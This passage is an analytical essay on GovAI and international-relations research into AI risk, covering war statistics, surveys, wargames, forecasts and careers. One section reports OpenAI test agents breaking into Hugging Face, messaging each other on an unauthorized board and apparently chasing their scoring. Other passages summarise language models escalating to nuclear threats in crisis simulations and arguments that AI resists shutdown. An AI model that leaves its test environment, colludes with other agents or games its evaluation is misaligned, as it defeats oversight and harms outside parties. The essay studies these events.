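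(8,000,000,000^0.47 − 1,000,000,000^0.47) / (8,000,000,000^0.47 − 7,061^0.47) ≈ 0.62

Clauset didn't make this calculation, but his estimate supports Dafoe's claim if the power law continues all the way to the ceiling. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Exponent *α* | Largest possible war | Share of expected deaths in wars larger than the Second World War | Share in wars that kill over a billion |
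|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | 8 billion | 95% | 62% |
| 1.53 | 1.5 billion | 88% | 17% |
| 1.8 | 8 billion | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 8 billion | 44% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 8 billion | 2% | 0.2% |

The ceiling of 1.5 billion deaths is about 19 percent of the world's population today. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no armed conflict has ever killed a larger share. If that is the limit, Dafoe's claim about billion-death wars fails. Data on past wars can't show which ceiling is right, because a very high ceiling has almost no effect on the distribution until wars get close to it. The weaker claim that most expected deaths lie in wars larger than any on record holds under either ceiling, but not if the exponent is 2 or more.

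A war with a billion deaths would also be 60 times as deadly as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data. Whether such a war is possible depends on things like the number of nuclear weapons and what happens to harvests afterward. A curve fitted largely to wars fought with rifles and artillery can't show whether such a war is possible. The curve also leaves out civilians, who would probably be most of the victims.

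The data do support part of what Dafoe said. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts over 2,000 years and concluded that the true average number of deaths is at least 1.5 times the average in the record, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst cases. Clauset also gives reason to doubt that great-power war is obsolete. Only five wars between 1940 and 2003 had more than 26,625 battle deaths, compared with 19 from 1823 to 1939. But when he simulated a world in which the danger never changed, 62 percent of the simulations had a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-1940 pattern would have to last about another century before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck. The danger may have changed since 1945, but probably not dramatically.

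For AI, the argument is only an analogy. Scholars of war can fit a curve to small wars and debate how far it extends, but there is no long record of small AI catastrophes to extrapolate from.

### Where the papers appeared

Getting published was a practical problem for scholars who wanted to work on AI. According to GovAI's report for 2020, *The Suffragist Peace* and Dafoe's two papers on coercion went to *International Organization*, the *Journal of Politics* and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. All three drew on survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read. For one of the papers, researchers asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China.

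The papers on AI mostly appeared outside political science journals. Of the 13 works that GovAI listed as its major reports and academic publications, six appeared in the proceedings of one conference on AI, ethics and society. Two were preprints, and two were GovAI's own working papers or technical reports. Only one, Ding and Dafoe's article on strategic assets, appeared in an international relations journal.

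This fits the complaint that political science journals don't reward speculative work, but it doesn't prove it. One of the six conference papers reported a survey of 2,000 Americans, so it didn't end up there for lack of data. Researchers may also choose conferences because they publish quickly and reach the people who build AI, and the list doesn't show which papers a journal had rejected. Still, a young political scientist could see which kind of work got into the best-known journals. Survey experiments made up 44 percent of the new causal designs in 2023, so it was much easier to meet the discipline's standard by studying what the public thinks about AI than by studying whether AI will cause a war.

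### Doubts inside GovAI

An empirical scholar could also object that the case for worrying about AI relied on vague words. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe said that "big things are going to happen with machine intelligence" at some point between about 2020 and 2080. By 2026 most people would agree that big things had happened, but the prediction was hard to get wrong because it covered 60 years and didn't define "big things".

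Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at GovAI, made a more thorough version of this objection in a 2020 podcast interview about the classic arguments that advanced AI would cause a catastrophic accident. According to GovAI's summary, he thought these arguments often relied on poorly defined abstractions, such as "optimisation power" and "goals", and on toy thought experiments, which might not be strong evidence. In the best-known of these experiments, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them.

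The three main claims in the classic arguments were that AI might improve very suddenly, that an extremely intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Even if all three are true, the goals an AI could have are weak evidence of the goals a real one will have. Most arrangements of steel beams would not hold up a bridge, but engineers don't choose an arrangement at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, although they may have less control over the result. The word "goal" is also much clearer for a chess program than for a system that writes an essay for one person and computer code for the next.

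Garfinkel still thought that work on AI safety and governance was very valuable. One reply was that people had taken the classic arguments too literally, and that newer arguments kept what was right in them and added better evidence. But he warned that people who had missed the flaws in the old arguments for years might be missing flaws in the new ones. Some of the evidence has since improved. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, researchers could study what real agents had done, although this is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

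His critique was mainly about accident risk. Arguments about structural risk have the advantage of precedent, since arms races and failed bargains have happened with other technologies. But they also use vague terms. IR scholars still disagree about what belongs in the offense-defense balance, and people use "race" for everything from military spending to hiring engineers.

### Is ignoring a risk also a judgment?

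Defenders of speculative research reply that nobody can avoid making a judgment about the future. A government that spends nothing on a risk is treating it as negligible, with no better data than the people who are worried. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe warned against rounding a small probability down to zero. To show how much might be at stake, he calculated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for the next billion years, each for a century, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would then save 1,000 lives on average. He added that the numbers were not meant to be taken too seriously, and that it is hard to know whether one's work has even that much effect.

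This is a good reason to do some research, but it doesn't help much in deciding which research. The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a report on AI arms races had a one in ten trillion chance of starting a race that ended in extinction, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives. Nobody can measure either probability, so people still have to judge a project by ordinary standards, such as whether its reasoning is sound and whether anyone could use the results.

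In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that estimates of existential risk from AI have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate them. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgments, which differ enormously. Dafoe had made a similar point about predicting when advanced AI would arrive, but he still told Wiblin and Harris that a large risk deserves some research and policy effort if nobody can rule it out. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

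The two positions lead to much the same policy on light measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, but to different policies on more burdensome ones. A treaty that restricted the development of advanced AI would require its members to give up a great deal for little benefit if the danger was small, and governments would have to decide whether to sign it without a probability of danger that anyone could check.

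## How do they study events that have not happened?

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to examine, so they have studied things they can observe now. They have asked the public and AI researchers what they expect, compared AI with earlier technologies, run games about imaginary crises and tracked how accurate predictions turned out to be. These methods produce real data, but researchers still have to argue that we can learn anything about a future war from an opinion or a game. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave them more direct evidence.

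### Asking the public about an arms race

In June 2018, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults using questions written by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, and GovAI (2019) published the results the following January. The survey was conventional political science. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov selected the 2,000 from 2,387 interviews to resemble the adult population. Zhang and Dafoe also registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to search the data for a striking result afterward.

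The survey included an experiment on arms-race messages. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else, and three other groups each read one more message:

- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
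- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they couldn't control. It ended with Elon Musk's claim that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but ended with Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or could be used for the good of the world.

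Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. GovAI's *Appendix B* contains the answers, which give these totals:

| Message | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
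|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Zhang and Dafoe found that the messages had little effect, except that the war-risk message reduced support for military investment. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they put this decrease at 27 percent. The share who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent, so the figure does not mean that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

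The 27 percent is apparently a fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe counted strong agreement as 2, neutral answers as 0 and strong disagreement as −2, and assigned the overall average to people who didn't know. On this scale, the average falls from 0.613 to 0.446, or 27 percent. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, it would have fallen from 3.613 to 3.446, or less than 5 percent. In GovAI's *Executive summary*, they wrote that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

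Even this small effect is uncertain. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation but had no such effect. Perhaps people reacted to Musk's mention of a world war, or Hawking's hopeful ending canceled out the warning. The difference could also be partly chance.

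The experiment can't show what happens when nobody mentions an arms race, because even the control group had read that one was beginning. It therefore doesn't test Dafoe's fear that such talk makes a race more likely. It does suggest that many Americans didn't see competing and cooperating as alternatives, since support for one statement was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05).

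Surveys can also reveal mistaken beliefs about a rival. Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their respondents to rate American AI research and half to rate China's. About 46 percent rated the American work above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent for China's. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (July 2026) reported that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, although many weren't sure. American companies were still ahead at the time. A politician who wants to spend more on military AI may therefore find the public receptive whichever country is actually ahead.

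### Asking the people who build AI

In 2016, Zhang and Dafoe had also worked with two other colleagues on a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research organization. GovAI counted the resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, among its main publications for 2018. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The main question is when there will be a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the latest round.

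| Year of survey | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The median forecast has moved earlier in every round, by two, 12 and then five years. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, so this pattern suggests that researchers kept underestimating progress. But there have been only three revisions, and the largest was probably due in large part to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

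The answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2024 survey, the median date for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This gap is hard to explain, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain it either. Many respondents probably had no settled view on the date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

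AI researchers know a lot about how their methods work, but such a forecast may need different knowledge. The date also depends on how much money investors will spend, how many chips factories can make and whether governments intervene. Economists and political scientists know more about some of these things. Researchers also get little practice at long-range forecasting, because they don't find out for decades whether they were right.

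The people who answer may not be typical either. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. Researchers at the most advanced companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. These two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either one is.

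The public expected advanced AI much sooner than the researchers did. When Zhang and Dafoe combined their respondents' forecasts using Grace's method, the 50 percent date was 2026, 35 years before the researchers' date. Their definition of advanced AI was easier to meet, since machines had to beat only the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap, because a pilot survey with a different definition had given similar results. But the pilot's definition also used the average person as its standard, so its results don't rule out that explanation. Researchers' forecasts have since moved 19 years closer to the public's date. This doesn't show that the public understood AI better, since the forecasts of people who expect everything to happen soon will look more accurate whenever progress is fast.

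Respondents to the 2024 survey gave an average chance of 18 percent, and a median of 10 percent, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A political scientist can learn little about the cause from these numbers, because a researcher who fears a war between governments and one who fears a badly designed objective could both answer 10 percent.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about particular dangers, including the AI race. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they estimated a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. But "catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single cyberattack might cause losses that large without killing anyone.

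### Choosing a precedent

Historical analogy avoids some of these problems because the events happened, but the researcher has to decide which events are relevant, and that choice can determine the conclusion. Dafoe compared AI with both electricity and nuclear weapons, and he told Wiblin and Harris that national AI champions might resemble the oil companies, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers that governments had once built up. People who start from the atomic bomb will ask who should control AI, those who start from aircraft will think about subsidies and trade, and those who start from electricity would hardly ever propose a treaty.

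Even the phrase "arms race" is often an analogy. Dafoe complained that people used it for nonmilitary rivalries, such as competition for talented employees or between Google and Facebook.

Researchers tend to choose cases that resemble AI or that had interesting outcomes. Choosing cases by their outcomes can mislead them. Suppose historians could list 40 past efforts to develop a technology, of which 30 were races and ten were not. Six of the races and two of the other efforts led to a serious accident, a rate of 20 percent in both groups. A researcher who studied only the eight accidents would find that six happened in races and might blame racing, although it had made no difference to the accident rate.

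*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* is open to the objection that it chose its cases by their outcome, which political scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. Its three historical cases were all disasters. Many other organizations may have drifted in the same way without a disaster, and nobody would have written a book about them.

The usual remedy is to choose cases by a rule before looking at how they ended, and to include those in which nothing dramatic happened. This is difficult for AI because scholars do not agree on which technologies are comparable. A scholar who thinks AI is mainly a weapon would choose very different cases from one who thinks it is mainly a business tool, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

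A single case, such as the Baruch Plan, can refute a claim that something never happens. Cases can also reveal motives, because archives contain letters and memos that people wrote before they knew the outcome. This is an advantage over surveys, in which people guess how they would act.

### Playing through a crisis

Armed forces have long used wargames to prepare for wars that have not happened. In Intelligence Rising, a wargame about the future of AI, players act as governments and technology companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They reported that AI races tended to be destabilizing, and that players often reached international agreements that were hard to maintain.

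This fits the structural view, but the game can't confirm it. Its designers had to decide how much a lead is worth and how often unsafe AI causes a disaster, so some of the danger comes from rules written by people interested in AI risk. Players also know they won't face real consequences for their choices. The games are better for finding problems that a theorist might miss, such as how a government responds if its leading company refuses to cooperate.

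Max Lamparth and colleagues used a more controlled design in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave language models the same scenario. The people and the models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Because the experts played in teams, the study had far fewer than 214 independent human decisions.

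Games between language models are much cheaper to run. A researcher can repeat a crisis hundreds of times and change one detail, which nobody can do with real governments. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes such an experiment with nine models. Two imaginary countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. In each round they choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and it must publicly arm them at level 9 before it can launch. The models receive the same history in different languages, so a difference in their choices in round 10 must come from the language.

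This design meets a standard of causal inference that studies of real crises usually can't, but its results may reveal little about the world outside the game. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins, and the rules include no retaliation. A launch may therefore reflect a dangerous attitude to nuclear war, or simply the fact that launching wins the game. Several models also refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike and took part only when the researchers presented the question as part of an academic game, so a model that launches in the game might refuse to advise a real general.

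Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models more options, on a scale that rose to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear exchange. All the models made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often, and all-out nuclear war was rare. The game sometimes escalated a move at random, which in two cases turned a less extreme step chosen by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

The models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. Payne suggested that training may teach them to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Real governments do make concessions, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. A simulation in which nobody backs down will probably overstate the danger of a crisis between human leaders.

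The same result matters more to a government considering AI advice in a crisis, because the study then tests the models themselves instead of using them as stand-ins for politicians. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. It cites research on escalation by Sarah Kreps, one of GovAI's visitors in 2019, so IR scholarship has some influence on how researchers test the models. But developers replace models every few months, and a finding about GPT-5.2 may not hold for its successor.

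### Keeping score of forecasts

Forecasters who make many specific predictions can be publicly shown to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and then measures their accuracy. A Bloomberg writer, in an article that appeared in Greek on Insider.gr, called this the best attempt they knew of to predict where AI is going.

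In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel thought that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". But the experts disagreed widely on particulars. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. Because their views differed so much, an average would match very few of them.

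The panel's results are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible speeds of AI progress and asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each was closest to what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute's report at first presented as if it were the probability of that scenario. But if every expert were sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average would be 23 percent even though nobody expected a majority to choose it. After criticism from readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording.

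In spring 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Yet in 2024 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had given an earlier date, 2042, for the harder achievement of machines that could do every task, including physical ones.

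Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast was that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots could arguably do this by 2023. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2035. An AI did so in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent test results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

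These are mostly failures to predict how well AI would do on tests. A forecaster can underestimate test scores and still overestimate how quickly businesses or armies will change, so the record doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier. It is even weaker evidence about war, because a forecaster could predict mathematics benchmark results correctly and have no idea how Beijing would react to an American breakthrough.

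Forecasts are also hard to use as a guide to policy. A government would like to know the chance of a disaster with a treaty and without one. An institute can ask forecasters for both estimates, but only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can ever score the other estimate.

### Agents that broke into a real company

During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the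 test would score them.

Researchers could now read what the agents had written to one another at the time. With a survey or a game, researchers have to guess whether people or models would act the same way if the consequences were real. These agents broke into a real company's systems, although they may not have clearly distinguished the test from the outside world.

The attack is also unusually good evidence about incentives, at least those of the agents. On METR's account, the agents were interested in the scoring, so the reward OpenAI set probably influenced what they did. About 500 agents didn't join, and researchers could study how they differed from the 700 that did. But the agents were communicating, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others, which for some purposes makes the attack closer to a single observation than to 1,200.

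Researchers could also repeat the event, which historians of a war cannot do. OpenAI could rerun the test in a properly sealed environment, without the message board or with different scoring, and see how often the agents still attacked. Researchers could apply the one-agent test for structural risk directly by leaving out one agent. Removing one of the roughly 700 agents would probably have changed little, unless that agent had organized the others.

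The answer is different if OpenAI counts as the one actor, because it would probably have prevented the attack if it had isolated its agents properly. Whether the attack was structural then depends on why OpenAI hadn't done so, and investigators can't learn that from the agents' messages. Competition may have left too little time to check the test environment, or the engineers may have made a mistake that they would have made even without rivals. As in the Uber case, investigators would need to examine the company's schedules, budgets and any warnings that managers had overruled.

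Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr. Competition could have made all of them careless, or they could all have been using similar agents and tests without realizing how capable the agents had become. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare these companies with others under less competitive pressure, which the AI industry doesn't offer.

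Researchers would also need to know about incidents that nobody reported. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects 8, while a less careful company has 20 and detects 4. If both publish everything they find, the more careful company will look twice as dangerous. A company that expects bad publicity or an investigation also has a reason not to look very hard, so the incentives that researchers want to study affect which incidents they see.

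## What careers did they follow, and which did they create?

Around 2018, very few employers would pay someone to study these questions. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Miles Brundage, then at FHI, included a nearly complete list of places doing serious long-term research on AI policy, with only eight entries. Three were the AI developers DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. The rest were GovAI, a joint entry for two centers at Cambridge, and three think tanks. Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of all work on AI policy concerned the highly capable systems that developers might build in future.

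A newcomer could start a doctorate, try for a post at FHI or go into policy. A doctorate required a supervisor who would accept a speculative subject, and Dafoe had found several at Oxford and Yale. He told Wiblin and Harris that moving into the field was risky for someone in a traditional discipline but also safe in a way, because industry, governments and philanthropists all wanted people who understood AI. It was less safe for those who wanted professorships, because candidates needed articles in political science journals, where GovAI's work on AI seldom appeared.

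Carrick Flynn, FHI's main recruiter, explained in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) why most people would find it hard to contribute directly. The field's main questions were so tangled that it first needed people who could turn them into problems others could work on. Flynn had tried this "disentanglement research" himself without success, and the only sign of talent he knew of was having done it before. FHI also wanted some specialists, including experts on Chinese politics and IR scholars who had studied cooperation, institutional design or the history of transformative technologies. An IR scholar therefore had a better chance than most, but FHI could take on only a few people.

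Flynn advised everyone else to seek a position of influence, especially in the US federal government, and to be ready to act at short notice. He didn't want them to push for particular policies yet, because lawmakers rarely reverse a law they have just passed and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. His post now carries the label "no longer endorsed", so it is evidence only of how he saw the field in 2017, when he was recruiting for FHI.

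### Why train people instead of writing answers?

Dafoe made the case for this kind of preparation in his 2020 essay. A chief executive, a general or a head of state will eventually make the decisions that matter, and research is useful if it helps them decide well. Dafoe estimated that, for AI governance, "perhaps ~80%" of the value of research lay outside what he called the product model, the common assumption that research helps by providing a written answer. He thought that model suited well-defined problems, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

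Most of this value came from building up the people in the field. Research draws in experts from other fields, makes researchers more competent, and gives authority to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. It also widens the network and gives senior researchers a way to test, train and place junior ones. Dafoe called this the field-building model.

He used international control of AI as an example. He thought any plan written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail" because too much would depend on details nobody could foresee. But he also thought people who had tried to write one would be better prepared when governments needed a real plan.

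Dafoe saw the same pattern in the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. Yet the outcome in 1946 depended on things Wells couldn't have known, such as Soviet espionage and the bargaining over Eastern Europe. It also depended on individuals. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled it, and Baruch then argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that experts should be ready to adapt what they know and that they need "trusted access to those who have power."

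The 80 percent is a guess that nobody can check. It was also convenient for the director of a research group, who could tell donors that a project had been worthwhile even if nobody used its papers. But Dafoe expected written answers to matter more once a problem became urgent and well defined. He also thought a group might build the field best by concentrating on good research anyway, which at least gives outsiders something to judge.

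### From five fellows to 81

GovAI launched its Fellowship in 2019 and accepted five of more than 250 applicants. That year it also took on Garfinkel and Zwetsloot as doctoral scholars, and Leung became its first member to complete a doctorate at Oxford. The visits by Trager, Barnhart and Kreps brought in expertise faster than either program, because these scholars already had it.

By 2025, GovAI was running three rounds of the Fellowship a year, two in London and one in Washington. Fellows spend three months on a supervised project of their own choice and attend seminars. GovAI received 18,000 applications, up from 9,700 in 2024. Its annual report lists 81 fellows, but the director's note in the same report gives 74. Using the higher figure, about one application in 220 succeeded, compared with at most one in 50 in 2019.

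GovAI also supported 15 Research Scholars in one-year posts, and lent some staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Another 16 people finished its part-time online policy course. For 2026 it planned about 100 fellowships and 18 to 20 Research Scholars. It was also testing a track for people who want to work in areas such as communications or fundraising, because the field now needs people in roles other than research.

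About 60 percent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields. This is a good placement rate, but it doesn't show how much the Fellowship helped, because people who win such competitive places might have found a job anyway. If, for example, 60 of every 100 fellows got a job in the field, and 50 of every 100 equally strong applicants whom GovAI rejected did too, the Fellowship would be responsible for ten of those 60 jobs. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, but to estimate the effect it would also have to follow the people it narrowly turned down.

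### Where eleven of them went

The careers of the eleven best-known early members and associates show more about the routes people took. They can't show what usually happened to people who entered the field, because someone who left for an unrelated job after a year would not be among the eleven.

The posts dated 2026 come from GovAI's team page. That page doesn't list Zwetsloot, Flynn or Maas, so the posts given for them are earlier ones, which they may have left. Flynn's comes from Brookings' undated biography, *Carrick Flynn*, which also describes him as GovAI's founding assistant director.

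| Destination | Person | Post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Jeffrey Ding | Assistant professor of political science, George Washington University | 2026 |
| University | Baobao Zhang | Associate professor of political science, Syracuse University | 2026 |
| AI company | Allan Dafoe | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind | 2026 |
| AI company | Toby Shevlane | Co-founder and chief executive, Mantic, an AI forecasting company | 2026 |
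| Government | Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute, and AI adviser to the prime minister | 2026 |
| Think tank or research center | Ben Garfinkel | Executive director, GovAI | 2026 |
| Think tank or research center | Robert Trager | International governance lead, GovAI | 2026 |
| Think tank or research center | Helen Toner | Interim executive director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2026 |
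| Think tank or research center | Remco Zwetsloot | Researcher, CSET | 2019 |
| Think tank or research center | Carrick Flynn | Research fellow, CSET | Undated |
| Think tank or research center | Matthijs Maas | Research affiliate, GovAI | 2019 |

The groups overlap, since CSET is part of Georgetown University and Trager also directs a research group at Oxford. Classifying people by a single post also leaves out their earlier jobs. Leung counts here as a government official, but she worked at OpenAI between 2021 and 2023, including as its governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She now reports directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She was appointed only six years after finishing her doctorate.

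Zwetsloot changed both his employer and his subject. In 2019, the year of the Lawfare article, he also co-wrote CSET reports on keeping leading AI talent in the United States and strengthening the American AI workforce. A government could act on these questions immediately, but they have little to do with theories of war.

Others started organizations. Brian Tse, who became a GovAI policy affiliate in 2019, founded Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. In 2026, GovAI advertised a one-year salaried post for people who wanted to start a new organization or project, saying that there were too few organizations to do all the important work.

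In 2017, Flynn predicted that untangling the field's questions would create jobs for "dozens or hundreds" of people. The jobs appeared, but progress in AI probably did more to create them than any research paper. Britain announced the institute where Leung works at a summit in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The Oxford group contributed mainly by having some members ready to take such jobs.

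### Close to decisions and close to the companies

Supporters of field-building see careers like Leung's as a success. They can also point to Markus Anderljung, a project manager at GovAI in 2018, who later served as a vice-chair in drawing up the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. These careers are good evidence that people from the group have worked close to important decisions. Showing that they improved those decisions is much harder, because nobody knows what a different adviser or vice-chair would have recommended.

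Critics object that AI companies have hired the scholars who were supposed to study them. Dafoe, who founded GovAI, and Barnhart, who first came to it as a visiting IR scholar, both now work at Google DeepMind. People inside a company learn things that outsiders can't, but they are usually less free to publish them, and their income depends on the company.

The structural framing makes this objection stronger. If competition pushes companies to take risks, replacing one employee with a more thoughtful one should barely reduce the danger. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper that excluded structural risks from its scope because an AI developer is badly placed to address them. By that reasoning, someone who wants to reduce structural risk should probably work outside an AI developer.

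One reply is that a senior employee can help companies agree to limit racing, as well as making their own company more careful. Such an agreement would change the incentives for all of the companies, and it would need people inside them who understood why it mattered. This is plausible for someone as senior as Dafoe but less so for a junior policy researcher.

Another reply is that working in companies was part of these scholars' plan. Brundage's guide recommended safety and policy jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Flynn suggested advising technology companies on policy. Brundage was affiliated with both GovAI and OpenAI by 2019, when GovAI listed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 among its affiliates' publications. This answers the charge that the companies diverted the group from its purpose, but the group's early closeness to them adds to the concern about its independence.

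Under its conflict-of-interest policy, GovAI asks staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict, and also to keep their opinions to themselves if the conflict is strong. GovAI doesn't currently accept donations from for-profit organizations. When it published the policy, Dafoe was chairing its advisory board while working at DeepMind. He is no longer on the board, and GovAI's team page doesn't describe any of the four current members as working for an AI developer.

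The rules handle existing conflicts of interest better than hopes of a future job. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both hired people from GovAI's 2025 fellowships. A fellow who wants to work at one of these companies has a reason to criticize it gently, but has no conflict to declare yet. Refusing company money also leaves some financial links in place, because Jaan Tallinn, one of GovAI's donors, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

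### Who got in and who will teach

Flynn addressed his 2017 advice to effective altruists and like-minded people. He told them to attend the movement's meetings and conferences, and hoped that AI strategy would become a "sub-community" within it with "a strong self-reinforcing career network." Brundage's guide was published by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization. In 2019, members of GovAI gave at least four talks at effective altruism conferences. People in these circles were therefore much more likely than a typical IR graduate student to hear about the field and to have advice on how to enter it.

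Most of the money also came from these circles, above all from Open Philanthropy. The donors and researchers overlap too. Michael Aird, whom GovAI lists as an affiliate, directs the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders in 2025. Critics worry that people in such a network will choose others who already agree with them. Dafoe's field-building model is vulnerable to the same problem because it aims to give prestige to people with "thoughtful perspectives" on long-term risks, and the people already in the field largely decide which perspectives are thoughtful.

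In the group's defense, few other donors would have paid for this work in 2017, and Dafoe wanted the community to become a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". The 18,000 applications in 2025 suggest that many people outside the original circle now know about GovAI. But they don't show whom GovAI selects, and even a varied group of fellows could learn to see the subject in much the same way.

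The objection about tenure is harder to answer. Only two of the eleven, Ding and Zhang, have posts in political science departments. In the United States, associate professors usually have tenure and assistant professors usually don't, so perhaps only Zhang has a permanent position. Dafoe left an associate professorship at Oxford for DeepMind. Professors matter to a young field because they can supervise doctorates and stay with a subject for decades. A three-month fellowship can introduce someone to AI governance but can't replace several years of supervised research.

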